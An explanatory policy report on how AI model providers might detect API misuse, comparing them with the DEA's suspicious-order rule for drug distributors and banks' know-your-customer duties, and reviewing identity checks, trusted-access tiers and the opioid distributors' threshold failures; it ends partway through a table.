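# Detecting misuse by API customers: know-your-customer checks and suspicious order monitoring for AI model providers

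## What a model provider can see, and the two monitoring systems it could copy

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program send requests to another and get answers back. Almost anyone who pays can build on the model. A hospital might use it to summarise notes, and a games studio might use it to write dialogue. A few customers use the model to write fraudulent letters, break into computer networks or get help with weapons, and some collect its answers in bulk to train a rival model, which is called illicit distillation. Misuse detection means finding these customers and deciding what to do about them.

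US law requires two older industries to do similar work. Wholesale drug distributors must watch for suspicious orders from pharmacies. Banks must do know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who their customers are and what they want an account for, and must then watch the payments. A model provider designing its own checks can study what both industries tried and where it went wrong, provided it knows how far its own position resembles theirs.

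### From the provider to the end user

A small company might sell a tool for writing marketing emails without having a model of its own. When a subscriber asks for an email about a spring sale, the tool adds instructions to the request and sends it to a model provider, which returns a draft and bills the company. The company is the API customer, and the subscriber is the end user, whose identity the provider usually doesn't know. If one subscriber is a fraudster who uses the tool to write messages impersonating a bank, the provider receives those requests mixed in with thousands about spring sales, all under the company's account and from its server's network address.

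The provider can still see the company's payment details, the text of each request and output, and the time and size of every exchange. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists what such a provider could log: the request, the response, their metadata (start time, network address, size, computing resources used), the by-products of processing, and anything the provider derives from these, such as a profile of how an account normally behaves. Providers already record some of this because they charge by use and have to count requests for billing, so counting an account's requests by the hour needs little new infrastructure. Analysing the text is more expensive and far more intrusive.

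What the provider cannot see matters as much. In the email example, it cannot tell which subscriber wrote the fake bank notices unless the company attaches an identifier to each request. Some API customers, often those with confidential data, also have contracts that specify zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and outputs. The provider can still check each request automatically while processing it, but nobody can go back a month later and read what the account was doing.

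The company might also buy the same model through a cloud platform, a large computing firm that sells access to several developers' models along with storage and servers. The platform then holds the contract and billing details, and depending on the terms it may also hold the logs, so the developer may know little about who is using its model. Or the company might buy from a reseller, which buys access and sells it on. Some resellers have the provider's permission. Those without it are also called proxy services, and their customers' combined traffic can look like one busy account to the provider.

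### The suspicious order rule

Prescription drugs reach patients through a similar chain. Manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors to pharmacies, and pharmacies to patients whom the distributor never meets. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires businesses that handle drugs such as opioids to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and to guard against diversion, the passage of legally made drugs into illegal use.

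Under 21 CFR 1301.74(b), a registered distributor must design and operate a system to identify suspicious orders, and must inform the DEA when it discovers one. An order counts as suspicious if its size is unusual, the customer orders with unusual frequency, or the order departs substantially from a normal pattern. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) confirms that neither the statute nor the regulations set a threshold, meaning a quantity above which a system raises an alert or stops the order. Each distributor decides whether to have thresholds and where to set them.

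*Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how one wholesaler's software applied the tests. The software compared each pharmacy's orders for a drug with that pharmacy's orders over the previous six months. It held an order if the order raised the pharmacy's 30-day total above its highest month, if the pharmacy had sent in more order forms than in any of those months, or if the timing was unusual for that pharmacy.

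The judge who first heard the Masters case inside the DEA thought the company had to report an order as suspicious only if its staff found that the order was likely to end in diversion. The agency's acting head disagreed, saying that a suspicion can rest on slight or inconclusive evidence and so requires much less than a likelihood. The appeals court accepted the agency's view that an order held by the program counted as suspicious unless staff had investigated and dispelled the doubt.

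Congress broadened the definition in 2018. Suspicious orders now "may include" those three types but are "not limited to" them, and the DEA concluded in the Federal Register (2020) that an order of ordinary size can be suspicious because of who is placing it. Anyone copying the broader rule would therefore need to know something about the customer, whereas the original three tests require only order records.

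### What banks must do

Banks start from the customer. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require a bank to know its customers, monitor their accounts and report what looks criminal to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* sets out the core requirements for customer checks and monitoring. A bank needs written procedures to identify and verify its customers and the people behind any company that opens an account, to understand the purpose of each relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, and to keep monitoring.

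FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines a company's beneficial owners as everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of it, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, so a company has between one and five. When a bank takes on a company as a customer, it must verify that these people are who they claim to be. But even under this system, the stricter of the two older ones, the bank need not investigate the ownership structure itself. It may rely on what the company's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

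The later steps are meant to catch some of what the checks at account opening miss. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, divides them into five stages: spotting unusual activity, managing the resulting alerts, deciding whether to report, filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), and watching for activity that continues. Among other cases, a bank must file a SAR on transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering or an attempt to evade the rules. It must also file one if the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

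A bank can recognise a payment as out of character only if it knows what is normal for the customer, which is why it asks about purpose when the account opens. The examiners' manual also warns against learning what is normal from the account's history alone. For example, a cheque-cashing shop would be expected to withdraw banknotes, since it pays them out to customers. If a shop has always deposited large sums in notes, new deposits will match its history even though they are very unusual for that type of business. Masters' program had the same weakness because it compared each pharmacy with its own past orders. If a pharmacy had been supplying the black market for six months, those orders would have given it a high limit.

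### Stopping an order and reporting a customer

The two duties differ once a suspicion arises. A distributor's default is not to ship. As Pillard put it, a distributor that has reported a suspicious order must either decline to ship it or investigate and ship only if it can determine that diversion is unlikely. A rule the DEA proposed in 2020 would keep that default. The distributor would have seven days to dispel every suspicious circumstance, and if it could not, it would have to report and refuse the order. The DEA's list of regulatory notices for July to early December 2026 includes a request for comments on suspicious orders but no final rule on them.

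A bank's main duty is to report, and it may often keep serving the customer. The fifth stage in the examiners' manual is monitoring and further reports on continuing activity, which would be largely unnecessary if banks closed every account after filing a SAR. Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and other agencies issued in October 2025, banks need not separately review the customer after filing, as long as their ordinary controls are reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity.

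The difference makes sense because tablets that have left the warehouse are hard to get back, while a payment leaves a trail that investigators can follow. A model's output is like the tablets, since nobody can recall it once the customer has a copy. But an account that a fraudster keeps using also produces evidence, as a bank account does. A provider therefore has reason to borrow from both systems, refusing outputs that are dangerous in themselves and watching accounts more closely where the harm builds up over many requests.

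### Alerts and mistakes

Every system of this kind produces alerts, which are flags for a person or a second system to review. An alert about a customer who has done nothing wrong is a false positive. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and the base rate is the share of all customers who are misusing the service. The base rate limits what a monitoring system can achieve, because if almost every customer is honest, most alerts can be false even when the system rarely misjudges a customer.

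Banks and drug distributors treat alerts differently. In banking, an alert marks activity as unusual, and the bank then decides whether there is anything to report. Masters, a distributor, argued for something similar, claiming that many of the orders its program held were not suspicious. It lost, partly because its employees had so often failed to check which ones were. A model provider that adopted the distributors' rule as the court read it would have to treat each unexamined alert as a suspicion. If misuse is rare, the provider would send the authorities a great many reports about innocent people.

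### An early proposal for AI services

Javadi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed monitoring AI customers in this way before the current generation of chatbots, when the typical service recognised faces or translated text. Providers then did little beyond imposing crude limits. Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon's service detected no more than 100 faces in one image. The Cambridge group suggested one component to gather audit information and another to search it for "misuse indicators", signs that a customer deserves a closer look.

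Some of their indicators target specific kinds of misuse. A high rate of face-detection requests, many faces in one picture, or many different faces over time could point to surveillance of a population, and repeated searches for the same face to tracking of one person. Other indicators flag only unusual activity, such as a customer suddenly using face recognition far more than before or behaving unlike other customers. The group borrowed this approach from intrusion detection in computer networks, but it closely resembles the drug rule's criteria of size, frequency and pattern, combined with the banks' comparison between peers. They also noted that someone might spread an attempt to reverse-engineer a model over several accounts, so that no single account would reveal it.

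The paper is a design sketch that tests no indicator on real traffic and describes the results of such monitoring only as signs of possible misuse. Its examples also come from services that each do one thing, such as face recognition, where a count of ten thousand faces an hour is informative. Ten thousand requests an hour to a general language model could be for almost anything.

They were more worried about European law as it stood in 2020. Monitoring content means processing personal data, some of it sensitive. For sensitive data, the provider would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, but it could hardly identify them without processing the data first. A provider that monitored content might also lose the protection EU law gave to passive hosts with no knowledge of wrongdoing, so it might prefer to "play dumb". They thought an explicit legal duty to monitor could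 remove the consent problem. US federal law already addresses part of the liability problem for banks by shielding them from civil claims over the suspicious activity they report.

### Where the comparison is weak

An opioid tablet is dangerous whoever holds it, and a distributor can count tablets. But most requests to a model are harmless taken alone, and their purpose is hidden. A request to find the weak point in a login page looks the same whether it comes from a company testing its own website or a criminal trying to break in. Providers can count requests, or the words in them, but the count is a poor measure of danger because a popular translation app will send more of both than nearly any criminal.

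Drug distribution is also a closed system. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, explains that registration and record-keeping exist so that registered businesses can account for each controlled drug from its creation until it reaches a patient or is destroyed. Quotas limit how much of certain drugs reaches the market. Around 1,250 companies send the DEA records of more than 72 million transactions a year. AI models have no comparable system. Customers can copy an output without limit, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the files needed to run it) and use it without a provider.

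Banks are a closer match here, because money is also harmless in itself and a bank always has to judge what it is for. A model provider that keeps its logs has one advantage over both distributors and banks, because it can read both the request and the reply, while a distributor sees an order form and a bank sees an amount and a recipient.

The drug rule fits illicit distillation best, because quantity is a large part of the offence. Someone copying a model needs many answers, so it is reasonable to look for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. Such a customer can still divide the work among several accounts or providers, much as a pharmacy can divide its orders among several wholesalers. The DEA responded to the pharmacies with a tool, launched in 2018 and extended in 2019, that lets a distributor look up how many others have supplied the same customer in the past six months and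 how much each sold.

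## Checking who the customer is

A customer who divides work among several accounts is easier to find if the provider knows who opened each one. Banks check a customer's identity, ownership, purpose and risk, and repeat the check when something changes. OpenAI and Anthropic now do parts of this, but not for every customer.

### Identity documents

Entering a name and an email address takes an honest customer a minute, but requiring them stops almost nobody because anyone can invent both. Identity verification is harder to get past. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a verification process called Verified Organization, which API customers had to complete to use some of its most advanced models. Singh reported in the *Business Standard* that the aim was to reduce unsafe use, that somebody had to present a government ID on the organisation's behalf, and that one ID could verify one organisation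 every 90 days.

The rule has since become stricter. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets a person verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. OpenAI requires the original physical ID, not a scan, screenshot or digital licence, and may ask for a selfie to compare with the photograph.

A criminal who has bought a scan of a stranger's passport should fail this check, and one who wants twenty verified accounts has to find twenty people to take it. But people who rent out their own passports and faces will pass, and a criminal can use them to build a network of fraudulent accounts.

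Verification also causes smaller problems for honest customers. A person who runs two companies can verify only one of them. Someone whose document the software misreads may have no remedy, because OpenAI does not override results by hand or explain individual decisions. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had documents ready after a failed attempt learned that the system allowed no retries and that support staff could not reset it. OpenAI now says that some verification flows may offer another attempt.

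A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access. This limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, but it also lets a fraudster use the ordinary models without passing the check.

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude chatbot for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broad triggers for the request, which may appear when a user opens certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Vague triggers are harder for a criminal to plan around, but honest users also can't tell when the request will come. Anthropic says the process usually takes under five minutes, and users get several attempts.

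These checks provide less information about API customers than they seem to. Anthropic added verification data to its privacy policy in July 2026, but only for consumer accounts. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* expressly excludes the developer platform, where companies buy API access under commercial terms.

### Owners and purposes

The provider learns little about the company behind an account by verifying an employee, so OpenAI may also verify the business. It can ask for the company's legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. It may then compare the answers with public records. This should catch a company that does not exist. An established firm can complete the paperwork in an hour, but a two-person startup may not yet have the documents.

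OpenAI's list of what to prepare does not include the names of the customer's owners, which a US bank must obtain. Asking for these names helps a provider detect sanctioned or previously banned people who sign up through a new company.

Public records are a weak substitute for asking the customer. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that people had to declare themselves on the new public registers of company owners but did not have to provide proof. The British register, for example, listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

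The question about purpose is the easiest to lie about. The answer still gives a provider a baseline to compare with later behaviour, as it does for a bank, and a false answer is grounds to end the contract. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant organisation to describe a research purpose that fits its institutional mission, and to use the access only for the activities in its approved application. It treats false or outdated information as a material breach. This burdens honest laboratories, which have to reveal their plans to an outside company and report any changes.

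Someone also has to judge whether the customer's answer is good enough. Sellers of synthetic DNA already make this decision when a customer orders a sequence from a dangerous organism. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that the decision can come down to subjective judgement and calls for standards that an auditor could check. Some sellers don't ask any questions, and the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that its staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their coworking space this way.

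### Access by level of risk

Banks run closer checks on customers they have judged to be high-risk. Model providers instead start everyone on a restricted model and lift some of the restrictions for customers who submit to more checks. This is called a trusted access programme. OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity is that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

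Since attackers and defenders send the same requests, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, tries to separate them by vetting the customer.

In summer 2026, OpenAI opened applications for two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. OpenAI describes Blue as the starting point for most security teams. With Blue access, several general-purpose models refuse less often when asked to analyse malicious software or check a patch. Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and allows authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Blue members still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which only Red members can have relaxed.

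Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in an intake form, and then Persona, an outside identity-verification company, contacts it for a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI itself assesses whether the organisation is eligible and decides which tier to grant. The Red tier requires the organisation to enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through one system their employer controls. For its most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

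Daybreak deals with the problem of unknown end users by limiting members to their own internal security work. They may not resell access, build it into a product or pass customers' requests through it, so the actual user should be someone within the vetted organisation. These rules also exclude security firms that want to offer the capability to their clients. OpenAI refers those firms to a separate partner programme.

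Individuals can apply for Blue but not ordinarily for Red, so an independent researcher gets less access than a company's security team doing the same work. Individuals must also log in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a small physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the passkey, which protects the account at every later login, from the ID check, which connects a real person to the account on the day they apply.

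Yubico (2026), which sells such devices, announced that the rule had taken effect on 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's page now gives existing members until 1 October to comply. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify.

The rule makes it much harder to steal a vetted account by tricking its owner into typing a password on a fake page. It does less to stop an owner from sharing the account, since the owner can hand a physical key to someone else. Honest members have to buy a key and guard it, because the stricter login settings turn off passwords and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

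### Checking again

Companies change hands and employees leave, so an initial check becomes less reliable over time. OpenAI's biology terms leave much of the updating to the customer. The customer must report material changes to its application and give notice within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also name someone to watch for insider threats. Meeting these requirements takes staff, and a dishonest customer can simply not report.

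Daybreak has a trigger for repeating identity checks that does not depend on the customer's honesty. Individuals who turn off the required login protection or no longer have a qualifying key can lose approval and must verify their identity again. OpenAI has also had to repeat checks after finding a technical fault in its own verification process. It withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, including those of honest users, and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not describe the fault or say how many people it affected, so readers cannot tell whether anyone passed who should have failed.

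### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

Biology is the hardest field for judging a request by its content. Some AI models design proteins, and no current method can reliably predict whether a new protein will be harmful. Comparing a design with known pathogens catches copies of them but misses anything truly new. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026) concludes that companies hosting these models should consider whether they trust the user as well as whether the output looks dangerous. It proposes a three-tier scheme that borrows from banking.

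In the first, a researcher applies through a university, hospital, government laboratory or company research division. The institution confirms who the researcher is and vouches for the proposed work. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and demands more of them for more dangerous models. It refuses anyone who is on the US government's sanctions and export-control lists or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution may sponsor an outsider, but is then responsible for that person's conduct.

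The second tier screens what the model produces. Suppose a researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines generates output resembling a viral protein. The system flags it, a reviewer sees that it fits the declared purpose, and the work continues. The same output from someone who had declared work on mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. The third tier combines these signals over weeks or months, and a person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

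The obvious drawback is that people without an institution have a harder time getting access. In the April 2026 journal version of their paper, Feldman and colleagues added a route for small biotechnology firms, which could find an established institution to sponsor them or pay a third party to vet them. A sponsor that could lose its own access if something goes wrong has good reason to refuse applicants it doesn't know, even honest ones.

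A larger problem is that a trusted institution can itself do worrying work. For example, a respected laboratory might openly study how to make a virus spread more easily. The researcher is who they claim to be, the institution has approved the project, and every alarming output matches the declared purpose. All three tiers would let the work through, because they check whether the customer is honest and consistent, not whether the project should go ahead.

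Feldman and colleagues admit that a state with enough money could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse access slowly and carefully. They say less about institutions whose judgement is poor or whose interests favour the research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for controlling data that could make biological models more dangerous, is more sceptical, arguing that oversight of this kind of risk probably shouldn't be left entirely to research institutions. It also notes that many US oversight rules bind only organisations that take government grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* makes the same criticism of the National Institutes of Health's biosafety guidelines. A host that treats a biosafety committee as a sign of trustworthiness may therefore find that a privately funded company isn't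 required to have one.

Feldman and colleagues cite as a precedent the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Under that program, institutions decide who may enter the laboratory, but the Justice Department also runs a security risk assessment on each individual. The February scheme has no equivalent government check for ordinary cases, though its inventors suggest federal vetting for the riskiest models.

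Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the models still block anything associated with weaponisation. This safeguard does not depend on the institution's judgement, and it limits the harm a mistaken approval can cause as long as the filter recognises what it should block. Current methods are bad at recognising this in protein design.

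### Asking for an anonymous company

Identity rules are only useful if the people responsible for applying them do so. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers to see how easily a criminal could buy a shell company, which has no real business but can hold a bank account and hide its owner. International standards require that the authorities be able to find the owner, but in practice this depends on the firms that set up the companies asking for identity documents.

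The team invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. Every consultant wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the arrangement confidential, and nearly all asked what documents the firm required. The researchers varied the sender at random. In the low-risk version, the sender came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government purchasing. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Yemen, Pakistan or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned legal penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

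Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The team ran a separate experiment on American firms. The results below are for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
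| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Mention of penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Offer of extra payment | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

The rules call for more scrutiny of riskier customers, but the firms either ignored them or treated them like anyone else. Firms answered the riskier customers less often, and because the researchers assigned the emails at random, this difference must be mostly an effect of who the customers appeared to be. Among the firms that did answer, about a third wanted certified documents, whether the customer looked harmless, corrupt or connected with terrorism.

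A criminal also needs only one careless seller. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach about 12 firms in the international sample, or 11 in the American one, before one offered a company without asking about identity. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American experiment asked for certified documents. Firms in tax havens, which have a worse reputation, did much better. So did several countries that license and inspect the sellers, some with nearly perfect records, which suggests that the check can work when somebody enforces it.

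Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that were answered with a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They searched for firms differently the second time, so the decline may not be real. But there was no visible improvement after ten years of stricter rules.

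Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Even though banks have licences to lose, they hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. The amount of money the customer offered to bring made just as little difference, so greed does not explain the result well. The researchers think staff may follow a standard routine out of habit, whoever is asking.

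A model provider could likewise collect forms from its customers that nobody reads. It could run the same test on itself by sending invented applicants with different risk profiles through its own checks and seeing whether the decisions differ. The experiments measured whether firms asked for documents, so they cannot show how often a good forgery would have passed.

### Pharmacies with valid licences

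The drug distributors failed in a different way. Their customers were licensed pharmacies registered with the DEA, so the distributors knew who they were. But in December 2018 the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* that distributors had taken on pharmacies in West Virginia without adequate vetting. Over about ten years, distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people.

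An identity check would not have found anything wrong with a registered pharmacy on a main street. It would have been more useful to ask about purpose and scale, such as how many patients the pharmacy had, which doctors wrote the prescriptions, and why a small town needed so many tablets. A model provider that only verifies a company's registration number knows about as little as those distributors did. It would do better to ask a new customer what it is building and how many people will use it.

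### The risk of keeping identity documents

Every check creates a record that someone can steal. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification, a developer on its forum objected in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that the data could be "auctioned off when another 'partner' goes bankrupt or gets hacked". Anthropic's users also pushed back in 2026. People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password, and a good image of a passport helps a thief pass the next company's identity check.

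The worry is plausible. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a security incident in which about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a US government-authorised system, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Companies also face legal risk. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook settled one such case for $650 million in 2021.

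Anthropic addresses this concern by having Persona hold the images. Anthropic staff can view a record when they need to, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the ID or selfie to its systems. This avoids leaving another copy of customers' documents with a company whose main business isn't handling identity documents. However, OpenAI also uses Persona for Daybreak, so Persona holds documents from several providers' customers, which makes it a more attractive target for thieves.

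Deleting the images quickly would help more. Anthropic says that Persona must delete them within time limits that Anthropic sets, but its help page does not give a number of days. Quick deletion conflicts with one reason for identifying customers, which is that police may ask about them a year later. A provider could delete the images but keep the verified name, the type of document and the date of the check. Investigators would then have a name to look for, and anyone who stole the records would get much less.

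The most effective way to protect customers' identity documents is to collect fewer of them. OpenAI verifies customers only for certain models and programmes, which keeps most passports out of the database and places the burden on those who want capabilities that could do serious damage. The drawback is that a customer who writes fraudulent letters with an ordinary model may never have to show an ID, and the provider will have to find that customer from the account's activity.

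## Setting limits on orders: the record of the opioid distributors

Drug distributors knew which pharmacies they were supplying but had to identify the bad ones from their orders. Many set a monthly threshold for each pharmacy's orders, a system that is cheap to run and that a model provider could easily copy. But several distributors with thresholds still shipped millions of pills to pharmacies in tiny towns.

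### How a threshold works

The distributor groups its products into drug families, so that every tablet containing hydrocodone, a common opioid painkiller, counts towards the same total. It gives each pharmacy a monthly limit for each family. Software adds up the pharmacy's orders and holds any order that takes the total over the limit, usually along with any later orders in the same family. An employee then investigates, and releases the order if the pharmacy has a good explanation or cancels it if the pharmacy made a typing error. Otherwise the distributor should cancel the order and report it to the DEA.

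The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report, which draws on internal documents from five distributors, shows how differently they set their limits. In 2007, McKesson started by limiting every customer to 8,000 doses a month of each of four drugs. In 2008, H.D. Smith, a regional distributor, sorted its customers into ten classes by monthly sales and set each limit at three times the class average. Cardinal Health based its limits on a customer's size, type and past orders. Miami-Luken, another regional distributor, had no working system until 2015. Until late 2012, it tracked only the share of a pharmacy's purchases that were controlled drugs, which would not have changed if the pharmacy had doubled everything it bought.

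A pharmacy that reaches its limit can ask for a higher one, and it may have a good reason, such as a competitor closing or a hospice opening nearby. The distributor is supposed to check the explanation and record why it agreed. In a 2012 settlement with the DEA, Cardinal promised that two people would have to approve certain increases for its larger customers, but the first written policy the committee found with that rule dates from 2016.

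In a 2015 GAO survey that the committee cites, 36% of independent pharmacies said their distributors had not set any limits on their orders.

### Limits that did not fit the customer

H.D. Smith had no dosage limits before 2008. In May 2007, it took on Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson, West Virginia, as a customer. The pharmacy bought 19,100 doses of hydrocodone that July and 224,400 in November, and the files H.D. Smith gave the committee contain no explanation for the rise. H.D. Smith introduced limits in spring 2008 and never set the pharmacy's limit above 48,000 doses a month. In May 2008 alone, it reported 43 of the pharmacy's orders as suspicious.

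The limits reduced the flow of pills but could not reveal what was wrong with the pharmacy. H.D. Smith learned that from prescription records, which showed that two doctors had written 87% of the hydrocodone prescriptions. A few months earlier, the owner had ticked "no" on a form when asked whether any prescribers accounted for a disproportionate share. H.D. Smith told the DEA about the doctors in April 2008 but kept supplying the pharmacy until August 2009.

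Cardinal Health supplied Hurley Drug Company, about four blocks away. Between 9 and 23 June 2008, Cardinal raised Hurley's hydrocodone limit five times, from 10,000 doses a month to 155,000, and gave the committee no record of why. The new limit stayed in place for nearly three years. Hurley bought an average of about 53,000 doses a month from Cardinal in 2009 and 11,000 in 2010, so its orders apparently never set off an alert.

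In March 2011, Hurley was about to make Cardinal its main supplier, and Cardinal's staff assumed that Hurley would need a higher limit. When they checked Hurley's records, they found that it used about 51,000 doses a month, so they cut the limit to about 66,500 instead.

Family Discount Pharmacy, in a community of fewer than 1,800 people, was Cardinal's largest buyer of hydrocodone and oxycodone in West Virginia. Cardinal changed the pharmacy's hydrocodone limit 19 times in five years. In June 2008 the pharmacy reached its limit four times, and Cardinal raised it each time. By January 2010 the limit had risen from 27,000 doses a month to about 150,000.

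The pharmacy justified its requests by saying that a doctor named Katherine Hoover was writing more prescriptions, a pharmacy 12 miles away had closed, and customers were unhappy with the service at a nearby Kroger. An honest pharmacy could have given any of these reasons. Cardinal could have checked the closure with a phone call, but the committee found no record that it did.

In September 2008, Cardinal learned that two pharmacists in neighbouring Kentucky refused to fill Hoover's prescriptions. One of them described lines of people waiting outside Hoover's office. Cardinal looked into her background, but the files contain no sign that it reconsidered either pharmacy's order limits. It told the committee that medical privacy law kept it from requesting data that identified both prescriber and patient. But H.D. Smith obtained data on prescribers and found that Hoover had at one point written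 51% of Family Discount's hydrocodone prescriptions.

After the 2012 settlement, a new committee at Cardinal began reviewing the largest customers. It cut Family Discount's limit to about 100,000 doses in June and 75,000 in July. Cardinal reported ten of the pharmacy's orders as suspicious that year, all after the July cut. The lower limit led to these reports. The pharmacy's behaviour had not become more unusual, and it was buying less than in any of the previous three years.

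### McKesson and the limits it worked around

Sav-Rite No. 1 was a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. McKesson's staff were supposed to review any customer that bought more than 8,000 doses of hydrocodone in a month. In 2007, McKesson shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 doses a day, about 36 times the limit over a month. Under McKesson's manual, staff had to evaluate customers that exceeded the limit but did not have to block their orders.

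That June, McKesson told the DEA that it had done a first check of all its customers except chain pharmacies and veterans' hospitals. Internal emails show that staff had already singled out Sav-Rite in May. McKesson kept supplying the pharmacy until November, and the committee estimated that it shipped about two million more doses in that time. Its chief executive, John Hammergren, later told Congress that the company's systems had not been automated enough to flag the pharmacy quickly.

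In 2008 McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and it began automatically blocking orders above the limit. Automatic blocking would have stopped most of the shipments to Sav-Rite. But a blocked order annoys the customer immediately, so staff have a reason to raise the limit before that happens.

According to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (January 2017), the government alleged that staff at McKesson's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, repeatedly raised pharmacies' order limits. Sometimes they did so because a pharmacy asked, and sometimes because they could see that it was about to reach its limit. Staff allegedly set other limits so high from the start that the customer would never reach them. Between June 2008 and May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs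 in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious, or about one in 100,000. All 16 involved one customer that McKesson had recently dropped.

McKesson paid $150 million, agreed to suspend sales of controlled drugs from centres in four states, and accepted an independent monitor. McKesson acknowledged in the settlement, which is not a court's finding, that it had failed to identify or report some orders it should have caught.

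An inspector visiting Aurora might have found that every pharmacy had a limit, that software enforced the limits, and that there were hardly any violations. The evidence of the problem was in the history of changes to the limits, which the inspector would have had to ask for.

### A pharmacy that grows slowly

A distributor can enforce its thresholds honestly and still miss a criminal who increases orders gradually. For example, its software might flag any month in which a pharmacy orders more than three times its average for the previous twelve months. The owner of a pharmacy that has bought 5,000 opioid pills a month for years could start selling to dealers and order 20% more each month. After a year, the pharmacy would be buying about 44,600 pills a month, nearly nine times as many as before, without triggering an alert.

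The table compares its orders with this limit and with a limit of three times the average for similar pharmacies, assuming they also buy 5,000 pills a month.

| Month | Pills ordered | Limit from the pharmacy's own history | Limit from similar pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 8,600 | 15,800 | 15,000 |
| 6 | 14,900 | 19,900 | 15,000 |
| 7 | 17,900 | 22,400 | 15,000 |
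| 9 | 25,800 | 29,700 | 15,000 |
| 12 | 44,600 | 49,500 | 15,000 |

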